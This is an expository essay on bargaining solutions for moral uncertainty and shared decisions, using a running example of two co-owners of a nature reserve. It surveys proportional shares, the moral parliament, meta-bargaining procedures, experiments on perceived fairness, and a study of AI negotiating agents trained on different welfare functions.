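In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected choice-worthiness. They based this mainly on the problem of dividing up decisions and on the odd treatment of lotteries, and named fanaticism as the most plausible reason to disagree. The abstract of their Global Priorities Institute working paper still gives this verdict. In the version published in 2024, they are more favourable to bargaining. They compare the Nash approach with a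 version of expected choice-worthiness that normalises theories by the structure of their values, find that both do much of what supporters of the moral parliament hoped for, and call it an "open question" which is better.

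## Dividing resources, votes or chances instead of adding utilities

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions need no common unit, but someone still has to measure each party's utilities to work out its gains. A simpler approach is to divide something that anyone can count, such as money, votes or chances to decide, and let the parties use their shares as they like. Two trustees could each give away half of their foundation's budget without comparing the value of their favourite causes.

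Most recent work on this approach is about one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, like the owner who finds Ana's and Ben's views equally convincing. Philosophers imagine that each theory has a representative who is certain of it. The more credence the person has in a theory, the more money, votes or chances its representative gets.

### Each view spends its own share

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a banker who gives most of her earnings to charity. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which global health is by far the best cause, and 40 per cent in a theory that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. Lloyd thinks the banker should give 60 per cent of the money to health and 40 per cent to climate.

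A weighted sum would instead give everything to one cause, as it did for James. If the theories share a unit, and a euro is worth 5 under each theory when spent on its favourite cause and 1 when spent on the other, then a euro for health has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 2.6 for climate. Health would get everything even if the banker's credence in the health theory were only 51 per cent.

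Under Lloyd's approach, each theory's representative owns a share of the money proportional to the banker's credence in that theory, so the health representative owns 60 per cent and the climate representative owns 40 per cent. They can spend it, swap it or sign contracts, and the banker should carry out the combined result. Here they have nothing to trade, so she splits the money 60/40. Lloyd defends the approach by comparing it to a market, in which a society with too little to satisfy everyone can give each person a fair share and let them trade.

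Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) proposes a similar approach called internal bargaining, in which the representatives divide the person's time as well as their money. Patrick Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant defend proportional splits in their 2025 paper in the journal *Ergo*. They point out that some large donors already divide billions of dollars between moral outlooks in roughly this way, although philosophers had hardly examined the practice.

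Trade matters when the representatives would otherwise work against each other. In an example from the *Ergo* paper, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If each representative spends half of Jane's savings, one pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Malaria nets also have some value on both theories. If spending everything on fertility treatment is worth 10 on the first theory, spending everything on contraception is worth 10 on the second, and spending everything on nets is worth 3 on both, a joint donation to nets is worth 3 on each theory. Separate spending is worth 0 on each. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat separate spending as the no-deal outcome and use the Nash solution to choose the contract, which puts all the money into nets.

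Representatives can also trade across time. In Lloyd's example with two decisions, each theory gets 750 if they share both decisions equally, and 1,100 if each controls the decision that matters more to it. Such trades would help the trustee who hoped to cure a rare disease and who, under range normalisation, decided only one grant in a hundred years. If each trustee instead had an even chance of deciding each grant, she could offer the other trustee full control of one ordinary grant in return for full control in the year when a cure is within reach. On the earlier figures, she would give up at most 0.02 and gain 0.5, while he would give up 0.15 and gain 0.3. She would still decide nearly half of the ordinary grants.

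### Comparisons between theories, and fanaticism

None of these trades requires comparing one theory's units with another's, because each representative only judges whether a deal is better than no deal according to their own theory.

The same feature limits fanaticism. Plant imagines a donor who can save a child's life or fund a charity that converts people to a religion. The donor has almost no credence in the religion, but if it is true, a saved soul is worth incomparably more than a life. Under a weighted sum, all the money can go to the conversions. With proportional shares, a view with 0.1 per cent credence gets 0.1 per cent of the money, however much is at stake. Similarly, someone with 10 per cent credence in the view that the rich must give away most of what they have would give roughly 10 per cent, or a little more.

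This protection limits how much each view's representative can spend, but even a small share can pay for something that damages what other views value. On an island reserve, 1 per cent of the budget might be enough to release rats among ground-nesting birds. If the representative of a view with 1 per cent credence favours this, the other representatives must accept it or pay to prevent it. Proportional shares work best when one view's projects don't damage what another view values, as in the banker's case.

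Ignoring the stakes is also a problem if theories are comparable. Lloyd considers a person who moves her credence from one theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much. Her shares don't change, although a supporter of weighted sums would say they should. Lloyd replies that such comparisons between theories are impossible. When someone says she now thinks stealing from big companies is outrageous rather than mildly wrong, he takes her to be comparing it with a benchmark within her own morality, such as killing. This reply is convincing for theories as different as Ana's and Ben's, but less so for two versions of one theory that agree about nearly everything, and Lloyd admits that he has no conclusive argument.

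### Jackson cases and choices that nobody can split

Splitting a resource can be the worst thing to do. In a "Jackson case", named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, someone should choose an option she knows is not the best, because every other option is too risky. In the standard example, 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all of them, blocking the wrong one kills all of them, and blocking neither kills ten. She should block neither, even though she knows that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone.

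Kaczmarek and colleagues adapt the example to moral uncertainty. Ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. The rescuer is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A and save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Block B and save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
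| Block neither and save some of each | 16 | 8 |
| Use half the bricks on each shaft | 0 | 0 |

If each representative used half the bricks on their preferred shaft, debris would wash into both and every animal would die. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore use a lottery that gives each representative an even chance of deciding. The lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Before the draw, the representatives agree to block neither shaft whoever wins, because that is better on both views, with a value of 16 on Singer's and 8 on Kagan's.

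Sometimes there is no such contract. Suppose someone could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires this and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. One representative wants to maximise the chance of a push and the other wants to minimise it, so they have nothing to trade, and the person should push with a probability of 10 per cent. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The co-authors also offer a second version, in which the person does whatever the lottery was most likely to select. She then doesn't push, but the less likely theory has no influence on the decision.

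Plant prefers to look for a trade with later decisions. He imagines a diner with 40 per cent credence in a theory on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, and 60 per cent in one that permits it. Half a portion of meat would still be seriously wrong on the stricter theory, so splitting the meal is a poor compromise. The diner could instead order salad and do more charity work later, if that matters more on the other theory. This seems sensible, provided that suitable decisions come up later and the diner keeps track of how far they should favour the other theory in return, but there is no time to arrange such a trade in the trolley case.

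When there are many indivisible items, Lloyd holds a separate draw for each. A single grant goes entirely to one theory, but with a thousand equal grants, each theory's share will almost certainly be close to the person's credence in it.

### Who sets the shares?

The approach assumes, without deriving it from anything more basic, that a theory with 60 per cent credence should get 60 per cent of the money. In the Nash model of moral uncertainty, credence determines bargaining power instead, and the results can differ. Lloyd supposes that the banker's health theory is risk-averse, so that 36 per cent of the money for certain is no worse by its standards than a 60 per cent chance of all of it. If the no-deal outcome is a lottery for the whole budget, the health representative will accept less than 60 per cent to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and the Nash model gives health only about half.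 Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose influence because it is cautious. He seems right when the lottery exists only in a model, but two owners on their way to court face a real risk, which puts the more cautious one in a weaker position.

Shares based on credence also give the representatives a stake in what the person learns. In Plant's example, a philanthropist is 40 per cent confident in one theory and 60 per cent in another, and expects that more study would leave her at 50/50. One representative would gain from this and the other would lose, so they disagree about whether she should study more. Lloyd replies that each representative is certain of their own theory, so they expect an infallible oracle to confirm it and would pay to consult one. This works for an oracle, but a representative who is certain of a theory might well expect a philosophy course to make the philanthropist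 less confident in it.

Ana and Ben need a different basis for their shares, because Ana doesn't lose land when the neighbours find Ben's view more convincing. They are equal co-owners, so half each seems fair, but half can be measured in different ways. Suppose 20 of the reserve's 100 hectares lie along a road and would sell for as much as the other 80. Equal areas give each owner 50 hectares, while equal market values give one owner 20 and the other 80. Neither owner cares about hectares or prices as such, so they could instead let one of them draw the boundary and the other choose a side. If each owner values a piece of land at the sum of the values of its parts, both can get at least half of the reserve's value by their own standards, without anyone having to compare those standards. Who draws the boundary can still matter, because the person who chooses may get much more than half.

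A similar problem arises when representatives have to agree on the terms of a trade. Lloyd wants a rule that also works for theories that violate the lottery axioms, so his rule uses only rankings. The candidates are the efficient agreements that nobody would refuse. Each representative scores an agreement by the fraction of candidates that are no better for them, and the rule picks the agreement whose lowest score is highest. If two representatives are haggling over working hours and would both accept anything from 0 to 100, they settle on 50. But the fraction depends on the scale used to measure the agreements. If they used squared hours, they would settle on the midpoint of 5,000, which is about 71 hours. Lloyd assumes hours are the right measure, which hardly anyone would dispute. If they were trading land, they might well disagree about whether to measure it in hectares or by market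 value.

### A parliament of moral views

The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom developed with Toby Ord, divides votes instead of money. In Bostrom's 2009 blog post *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?*, each theory is assigned delegates in proportion to its probability. Even a few delegates can win on an issue that is extremely important under their theory by giving way on others. For example, someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income.

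What the parliament holds equal is the number of votes for each percentage point of credence. This is fair in a familiar way, and splitting one theory into ten similar versions doesn't change the total number of delegates. But equal votes don't determine a decision until someone chooses a voting rule. Suppose a person has 55 per cent credence in Ana's view and 45 per cent in Ben's, and 100 delegates choose between the four plans and no deal. If they vote honestly and make no deals, the results are:

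| Voting rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Each delegate votes for one option | P |
| Each delegate votes for every option that is better than no deal | Q and R tie |
| Each delegate scores the options from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | Q |
| The same, with the sale to the developer on the ballot | P |

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, show that several existing theories correspond to voting rules of this kind. Following one's favourite theory means giving the largest party absolute power. Maximising a weighted sum means adding up the delegates' scores, and range normalisation is then a rule for filling in the ballot. The dispute about scales therefore becomes one about voting rules, and the developer's letter can still change the result.

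Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. A majority then has a reason to bargain, because every vote against it raises its chance of losing. Without a deal, the votes of the 100 delegates would give P a 55 per cent chance and S a 45 per cent chance. This lottery is worth 5.05 on Ana's view and 3.95 on Ben's. Plan Q is worth 8 and 5, so both groups do better by voting for Q. Plan R would be worse than the lottery on Ana's view.

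Bostrom and Ord avoid random decisions by having the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. This is harmless when the delegates are imaginary. But Ana and Ben would notice that no lottery was held, and the larger side would stop making concessions once it knew that it couldn't lose. Real parties who want the benefits of proportional chances have to be willing to hold the lottery.

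What the delegates would agree to is also easy to misjudge. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, and the rest in theories that object to pork, one of which also objects to clams. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, because none of them would object to it strongly. But Kira enjoys curry least, so the human-welfare delegates rank it last and would be better off with a 40 per cent chance of the pie. They have no reason to agree to the curry unless they get something in return. Their objection is weak only compared with what they care about in other decisions, since calling it weaker than other delegates' objections would require comparing stakes across theories, which the parliament was supposed to make unnecessary.

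The order of the votes matters as much as the voting rule. Given the credences of the woman with the legacy, the school beats the clinic, the forest beats the school, and the clinic beats the forest. If her delegates vote on two recipients at a time and the winner faces the third, the recipient left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses who gets the money. Newberry and Ord consider such cycles a major defect, but they think some defect of this kind is almost unavoidable for an approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach is either reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid, or inconsistent in its rankings.

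Putting more decisions on one agenda reduces the problem, but someone has to decide how many to include, as in Jenny's case. Newberry and Ord leave this to common sense. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest including every plan the person can decide on now, so Jenny would make her two choices together. This is reasonable, but it makes the right compromise depend partly on how far ahead a person can plan.

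### An equal chance to decide

The simplest way to avoid comparing utilities is random dictatorship, in which a draw gives each party an equal chance of being picked to decide. It requires only each party's favourite option, and nobody can gain by naming a false favourite, because the winner gets whatever they named. This makes it a good way to settle a dispute where no compromise is possible, such as which of two patients with equal claims gets the only hospital bed.

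Ana and Ben do have an option between the extremes, plan Q. Both prefer it to an even lottery between P and S, which is worth only 4.5 to each of them, so they have no reason to insist on the lottery. Both also prefer Q to running half of the reserve each, which is worth 4.5 to each of them as well.

An equal chance to decide can also expose one party to much greater harm than the other. If Ana's favourite is the plan worth 11 to her and −40 to Ben, the draw leaves him with −15 on average, even though he is as likely to win as she is. Ben will give up a lot to avoid this. If they bargain with the draw as the fallback and use the Nash solution, Ana gets 9.83 and Ben gets −0.5, so he is worse off than if the reserve had stayed as it is. The owners could prevent this by limiting the winner to outcomes that leave nobody worse off than no deal. Without trade, the draw would then be worth about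 4.8 to each of them.

### Trading from an equal start

Whether Ana and Ben start from two half-reserves or from a draw between P and S, they can agree on anything that gives each of them at least 4.5. On the Pareto frontier, these agreements range from a lottery that gives Ana 8.17 and Ben 4.5 to one that gives Ana 4.5 and Ben 7.63. Plan Q is in this range, but plan R is not. If the owners must choose one of the four plans, without lotteries, Q is the only one that is better for both than the starting point, so they have nothing left to bargain over.

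If they allow lotteries, they have to choose a point on the stretch, and the earlier rules disagree about which:

| How they choose | Agreement | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum, in the units of the reserve table | Q | 8 | 5 |
| Highest sum, after Ben doubles his column | 12.5% Q, 87.5% R | 4.5 | 7.63 |
| Nash solution | 65% Q, 35% R | 6.58 | 6.06 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 61% Q, 39% R | 6.45 | 6.16 |

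All the entries use Ben's original units. The equal start protects both owners, since even the worst of these results gives Ana as much as she would have had without trading. But doubling Ben's column still moves the highest sum from Q almost to R. The starting point also affects the rules that ignore units. The Nash solution gave Ana 7.33 and Ben 5.5 when measured from the reserve as it is now, so Ben has a reason to prefer starting from the draw and Ana has a reason to object.

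How much is left to settle depends on what the parties want. The banker's representatives have no use for each other's money, so once she has fixed their shares, she knows where every euro goes. Delegates in a parliament with equal votes still need a voting rule and an agenda before they can decide anything. A draw always produces a decision, but when a compromise like Q exists, the parties have good reason to bargain before they hold the draw. They then need a principle for dividing the gains from avoiding it.

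## When the parties disagree about the principle itself

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on what counts as no deal and are willing to use lotteries. Ana proposes the Nash solution, which gives her 7.33 and Ben 5.50. Ben proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives her 6.31 and him 6.27. Each does better under the rule they proposed, and each can cite a theorem to support it.

Every efficient rule picks a point on the Pareto frontier, and along the part the owners are arguing about, whatever benefits Ana hurts Ben. So whenever two efficient rules lead to different results, each owner does better under a different rule.

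Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, offers a further theorem. He starts from the lottery axioms, which he considers uncontroversial for a single person, and finds that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies them. He requires that the parties can never become strictly better or worse off by randomising. Together with other standard conditions, this leaves only relative utilitarianism. With utilities measured from no deal, that rule selects plan Q, which gives Ana 8 and Ben 5. Ana could gain another 0.67 by switching from Nash's argument to Peitler's.

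The owners may still be sincere. Ana may have believed in the Nash solution for years. One test is whether she would still want it if the two columns were swapped, so that it gave her 5.50 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave her 6.27. If she would, she is acting on principle, but Ben may be as well.

### Choosing a rule before the stakes are known

The owners might avoid the conflict by choosing a rule before they know whom it will favour. Suppose they expect to bargain over one more reserve, which is equally likely to be like the present one or its mirror image, with the numbers in the two columns swapped. Each owner then has the same prospects under each rule:

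| Rule | Average utility | Utility in the worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 6.50 | 5.00 |
| Nash | 6.42 | 5.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.29 | 6.27 |

These figures compare each owner's results in two situations, so they don't require a common unit. The owners no longer have opposite interests, but they can still disagree. An owner who wants the highest average chooses relative utilitarianism, and one who wants to protect the worse position chooses Kalai-Smorodinsky. This is an old dispute. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) point out in *Intuitions of Compromise* that Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined people choosing behind a veil of ignorance, yet Rawls concluded that they would protect the worst-off and Harsanyi that they would maximise expected value.

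A person who accepts the lottery axioms has a reason to side with Harsanyi here, because the utilities already reflect her attitude to risk. But as with Pivato's argument for relative utilitarianism, the averages apply only if each owner expects to be in each position equally often.

Agreeing on general conditions instead of a rule doesn't help once the parties know the stakes. Anyone who has read the theorems knows that independence leads to the Nash solution and monotonicity to Kalai-Smorodinsky, so when the reserve is one of the options, parties who debate independence are in effect debating whether Ana gets 7.33 or 6.31. The method works better for trustees writing the rules of a new foundation, since they don't know what their future options will be.

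### Focal points

Parties who care more about agreeing than about the exact terms can look for a rule that each expects the other to choose because it stands out. Game theorists call such a rule a focal point or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, two people who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main station, even if neither thinks it is the best place to meet.

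Treutlein argues that the Nash solution is a focal point partly because economists on Earth have already found it, so similar reasoners elsewhere are likely to find it too. He says in a footnote that this argument is informal and rests on a judgement of psychological plausibility, not on game-theoretic analysis. The evidence for that judgement comes from a single academic tradition, which might have favoured another rule if Nash had not published first.

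Which option stands out also depends on how people describe the problem. Ana and Ben have a table of four plans, and a lottery with a five-in-six chance of Q is unlikely to be the first option they notice in it. They might find it more natural to pick Q itself, or to toss a coin between Q and R. If they had a map instead of a table, they might divide the land down the middle.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) describes two players who want to do the same activity together but prefer different ones. If the payoffs are symmetrical, choosing the activity by tossing a fair coin that both can see maximises their total payoff and gives them equal expected payoffs. Every impartial rule the paper considers selects this solution. When the payoffs are asymmetrical, reasonable rules can select different outcomes, and the players may have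 no focal point.

### Bargaining over the rule

Another idea is to have the parties bargain over which rule to use. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), van Damme studied a procedure in which each party names a rule and demands what it would get under that rule. If the demands are incompatible, the parties discard every outcome that gives someone more than they demanded. They then apply both rules to the remaining outcomes to get new demands, and repeat.

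In the reserve case, Ana chooses the Nash solution and demands 7.33, while Ben chooses Kalai-Smorodinsky and demands 6.27. No outcome meets both demands, so they discard all outcomes worth more than 7.33 to Ana or more than 6.27 to Ben. The Nash outcome is still available, and discarding other options doesn't change the Nash solution, so Ana repeats her demand. Ben's rule depends on each party's largest possible gain, and his has fallen from 9.60 to 6.27. Applying the rule again gives him 5.86. In the next two rounds he demands 5.67 and then 5.59, approaching the 5.50 he gets under the Nash solution.

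Ben would have done no worse by naming Nash at the start. If both had named Kalai-Smorodinsky, Ana could have gained by switching to Nash. Van Damme proved that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem of this kind, meaning that if both parties name it, neither can gain by naming something else.

He allowed only rules that are efficient, scale-invariant, symmetric and sensitive to risk. Risk sensitivity roughly means that a party does at least as well when its opponent becomes more afraid of risk. Without a limit like this, Ben could name a rule that always gives him everything and never lower his demand. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) designed a version that lets the parties name any rule, works for any number of players and also supports the Nash solution.

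Ben can object that the procedure was biased against his rule. Each round treats his last demand as the most he could hope for, although plan S is still there and worth as much to him as before. Ana's rule ignores this change but his doesn't, so the procedure reduces his claim but not hers. Someone who already accepts independence of irrelevant alternatives won't mind this, but Ben rejects that condition.

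Other procedures lead to other solutions. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure in 1988 so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is optimal in van Damme's sense. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) modifies Chun's procedure so that only the equal-gains rule is an equilibrium. Ana and Ben can therefore disagree about the procedure too, with Ana proposing van Damme's and Ben proposing Chun's.

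Technical quality doesn't settle the disagreement either. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's procedure can produce inefficient results, and the 2003 paper reports the same defect in Chun's. A repaired version of each procedure avoids the defect and supports the same rule as the original.

### Giving weight to both rules

The owners could accept that both rules are reasonable and split the difference. The Nash lottery has a 17 per cent chance of R and the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery a 42 per cent chance. A lottery halfway between them has a 29 per cent chance of R and gives Ana 6.82 and Ben 5.88.

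Averaging the two parties' proposed rules works once, if both have already named their rules honestly. If they know about the averaging in advance, each has a reason to name a more extreme rule. Naeve-Steinweg's *The Averaging Mechanism* (1997) shows that under her step-by-step averaging procedure, each party's best strategy, whatever the other does, is to name the rule that gives that party all the gains.

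The result is still fairly moderate. It is the discrete Raiffa solution, which one can calculate by repeatedly taking the midpoint between the two extremes and treating it as the new no-deal outcome. In the reserve case:

1. The extremes are 9.67 for Ana with 0 for Ben, and 0 for Ana with 9.60 for Ben. The midpoint gives them 4.83 and 4.80.
2. From there, Ana could get up to 8.07 while Ben keeps his 4.80, and he could get up to 7.38 while she keeps her 4.83. The new midpoint gives them 6.45 and 6.09.
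3. One more round brings them to the Pareto frontier, at 6.50 and 6.13.

Ana and Ben may be content with this outcome, but neither has named the rule they consider fair. The procedure has therefore turned their disagreement about principles back into a conflict between their interests.

*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes a procedure for parties who propose different rules. It also raises the no-deal outcome step by step until it approaches the frontier. One way to do this is to start from what both proposals guarantee, which is at least 6.31 for Ana and at least 5.50 for Ben. If the owners use these amounts as the new no-deal outcome and apply both rules again, both rules lead to the point halfway along the frontier between the two proposals, because that part of the frontier is a straight line. This again gives Ana 6.82 and Ben 5.88.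 On a curved frontier, the owners might need several rounds.

The parties can also reach a rule through concessions, and it may be one that neither of them proposed. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, describe a procedure called Unanimous-Concession and show that it produces the Nash solution when the parties start from two egalitarian criteria that are duals of each other.

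### Does the argument ever end?

Every procedure for choosing a rule is open to the same objection as the rules themselves, because each owner can work out which procedure favours them. The owners could bargain over the procedure, but they would need another procedure for that bargaining.

Small details of the bargaining procedure can decide the outcome. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) models two negotiators who can revise their claims to reach a compromise or insist on them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The model gives the Nash solution if it allows no revisions and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if it allows all of them. Ana would therefore want to prohibit revisions, and Ben would want to allow them.

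In practice, the risk that talks will collapse can stop the regress. The choice between the two rules is worth 1.02 units to Ana and 0.77 to Ben, while a breakdown would lose them at least 6.31 and 5.50. Suppose one more round of argument carries a 10 per cent risk of collapse, and otherwise settles which of the two rules they use. If Ana concedes now, she gets 6.31 for certain, so she should continue only if she thinks her chance of winning the argument is above 69 per cent. For Ben the figure is 80 per cent. Their chances of winning must add up to 100 per cent, so if they judge them realistically, at least one of them should prefer to concede.

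This gives them a reason to stop but doesn't determine who should concede. They could toss a coin to choose the rule. Here no outcome is better for both than the toss, because both results lie on the same straight stretch of the frontier. In other cases, some third outcome may be better for both, and they could agree on it before tossing the coin.

The argument can also end because the parties already accept a procedure, such as a contract, a court or a local custom, for other reasons. Tatur's *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (2024) asks which bargaining outcomes a society can most easily sustain as a norm when people can impose a different outcome at a cost. Depending on his assumptions about technology, the answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of money or something else. An established norm saves people from reopening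 the question each time. Ben may still think the norm is unfair, but he has to weigh that against the disadvantages of having no norm.

Finally, the disagreement may not affect the decision. If Ana and Ben rule out lotteries and must choose one of the four plans, Q has the largest Nash product, by 40 to 32. Q also gives the owner who does worse 52 per cent of their largest possible gain, compared with 41 per cent under R, so someone with Ben's idea of fairness should choose it too. It seems sensible to check whether the competing principles lead to the same plan before debating axioms.

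### What people choose in experiments

Moore and colleagues asked adults in the United States to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. The participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
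|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the largest sum and proposal three has the largest product. Other scenarios were about waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart in which areas represented the sum, one in which volumes represented the product, or both. Each condition had 102 participants.

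In the main set of scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants without charts chose the product rule's proposal in 116 of 216 responses (54 per cent) and the sum rule's in 37 (17 per cent). With charts, the share choosing the product rule's proposal rose to between 67 and 76 per cent, depending on the chart. Even the chart designed to represent the sum did not reverse the preference. When both rules selected the same proposal, participants without charts chose it only 42 per cent of the time, barely above the third expected from guessing, so many of them seem to have struggled with the numbers alone.

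A preference for proposal three could be a preference for equality. Moore and colleagues therefore also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Where the two measures favoured different proposals, participants preferred the one with the higher product, however large the penalty. They also preferred it to the proposal favoured by Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off group most. This makes it less likely that participants were just looking for the most equal proposal, although the authors say they did not expect anyone to multiply the numbers in their head.

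The experiment didn't test scale invariance, which is the main advantage of the Nash solution for Ana and Ben. Within each scenario, all three groups gained in the same unit, so participants could compare a dollar for one group with a dollar for another.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose an earlier reform had already saved every group $100, and people counted the savings from before that reform. Proposal two would then give savings of $101, $201 and $201, and proposal three would give everyone $151, so proposal two would have the higher product. We can't tell from the participants' answers which baseline they would have considered fair, because the scenarios gave them only one.

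Disagreement between the two rules may also be fairly rare. It arose in 17 per cent of the scenarios that Moore and colleagues generated from random numbers. For three existing data sets of judgements about values and dilemmas, their counts imply rates between 0.7 and 1.5 per cent, although they report 15 per cent for one of the data sets.

In experiments reported in 1975, Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen tested the role of units more directly by having pairs divide chips that were worth more money to one player than to the other. If 60 chips are worth 2 cents each to the first player and 1 cent each to the second, and utility is proportional to money, the Nash solution gives each player 30 chips. The pairs equalised the money instead, which in this example would mean 20 chips for the first player and 40 for the second.

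In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had players divide lottery tickets, with each player trying to win their own prize. A player could only win or lose, so the chance of winning could serve as their utility whatever the prize was worth. The Nash solution was therefore an equal split of the tickets. Players who knew only their own prize tended to agree on a roughly equal split. When players knew both prizes and the prizes differed, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings in money.

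So people seem to use a common unit when they can see one. This suggests that a mediator who tells Ana and Ben what each plan is worth in euros may change what they consider fair, even though neither cares about the money. Scale invariance could still be the right condition for them, since they have no such unit.

In 1984, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people how to divide grapefruit and avocados justly between two people. Their respondents gave different answers depending on whether the numbers described how much each person's body needed the fruit or how much each person liked it. A rule that uses only utilities has to treat the two cases alike if the numbers are the same. Either the respondents made a mistake or justice depends on something that utilities leave out. The second explanation is plausible, since many people think a need creates a stronger claim than a taste. It is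 unclear whether a moral conviction like Ben's is more like a need or a taste.

Survey results are relevant to whether an agreement will last, because people are more likely to keep to terms they consider fair. They are weaker evidence about which rule is justified, because a majority can be wrong and these participants were judging other people's gains with nothing at stake. Someone who thinks moral theories should fit our considered judgements can give the results some weight, but would first want to know whether the judgements stay the same when the baseline or unit changes.

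Moore and colleagues think their findings support the view that people often judge what is right by imagining what everyone involved would agree to. One version of this view, resource-rational contractualism, holds that people usually approximate this ideal agreement with quicker methods, because working it out fully takes too much time and effort. In a 2026 debate about the theory, one commentator argued that bargainers also have to negotiate which principles apply, while they are uncertain about those principles and the social context is changing. On that view, asking what Ana and Ben would agree to can't settle which rule is right for them, since the rule is part of what they have to agree on.

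### Artificial agents trained on different principles

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when parties act on different principles without discussing them first. They imagined two companies that separately train negotiating programs, which then bargain with each other. Each program follows a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for the pair, such as the sum of their payoffs.

One of their games is a repeated, asymmetrical version of the problem in which two players want to do the same activity but prefer different ones. For illustration, suppose the first activity gives the players 4 and 1, the second gives them 2 each, and they get nothing if they choose differently. The first activity has the higher sum, the second is better for the worse-off player, and tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives the highest product of expected payoffs. An agent trained to maximise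 the sum always chooses the first activity, while an agent trained to avoid inequality may always choose the second. If it does, both agents get nothing, even though both are trying to cooperate.

In the experiments, independently trained agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the asymmetrical bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when they used the same welfare function, and much worse when they used different ones. In a more complex game of collecting coins on a grid, some agents also treated the other's use of a different welfare function as cheating and punished it.

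Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. The agent first checks whether the other is following a different welfare function and, if so, picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that none of its accepted functions can explain. They call agents that can switch in this way norm-adaptive. Cooperation improved considerably, and in the repeated game of matching activities it failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

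Flexible agents are easier to exploit, however. An agent that accepts two welfare functions ends up following the second if its partner accepts only that one. The same is true of Ana and Ben if each can either insist on their own rule or accept both:

| | Ben accepts both rules | Ben insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana accepts both rules** | 6.82, 5.88 | 6.31, 6.27 |
| **Ana insists on Nash** | 7.33, 5.50 | 0, 0 |

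Each entry gives Ana's utility and then Ben's. If both are flexible, each rule is equally likely. A party gains by insisting if the other is flexible, but the gain is small compared with the loss if both insist. Ana should insist only if she thinks Ben is less than about 7.5 per cent likely to do so, and for Ben the limit is about 6.5 per cent. Yet someone with a reputation for always insisting will do well against sensible people.

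These were small programs playing simple two-player games in 2021. The researchers made the task easier by letting the agents know each other's payoffs and by writing the list of welfare functions themselves. They suggested that future agents might learn to discuss which conditions a bargaining rule should meet. But agents can also differ in how they resolve disagreements about principles. If one agent chooses evenly among the rules it accepts and the other usually tries its favourite first, the one that chooses evenly will give way more often.
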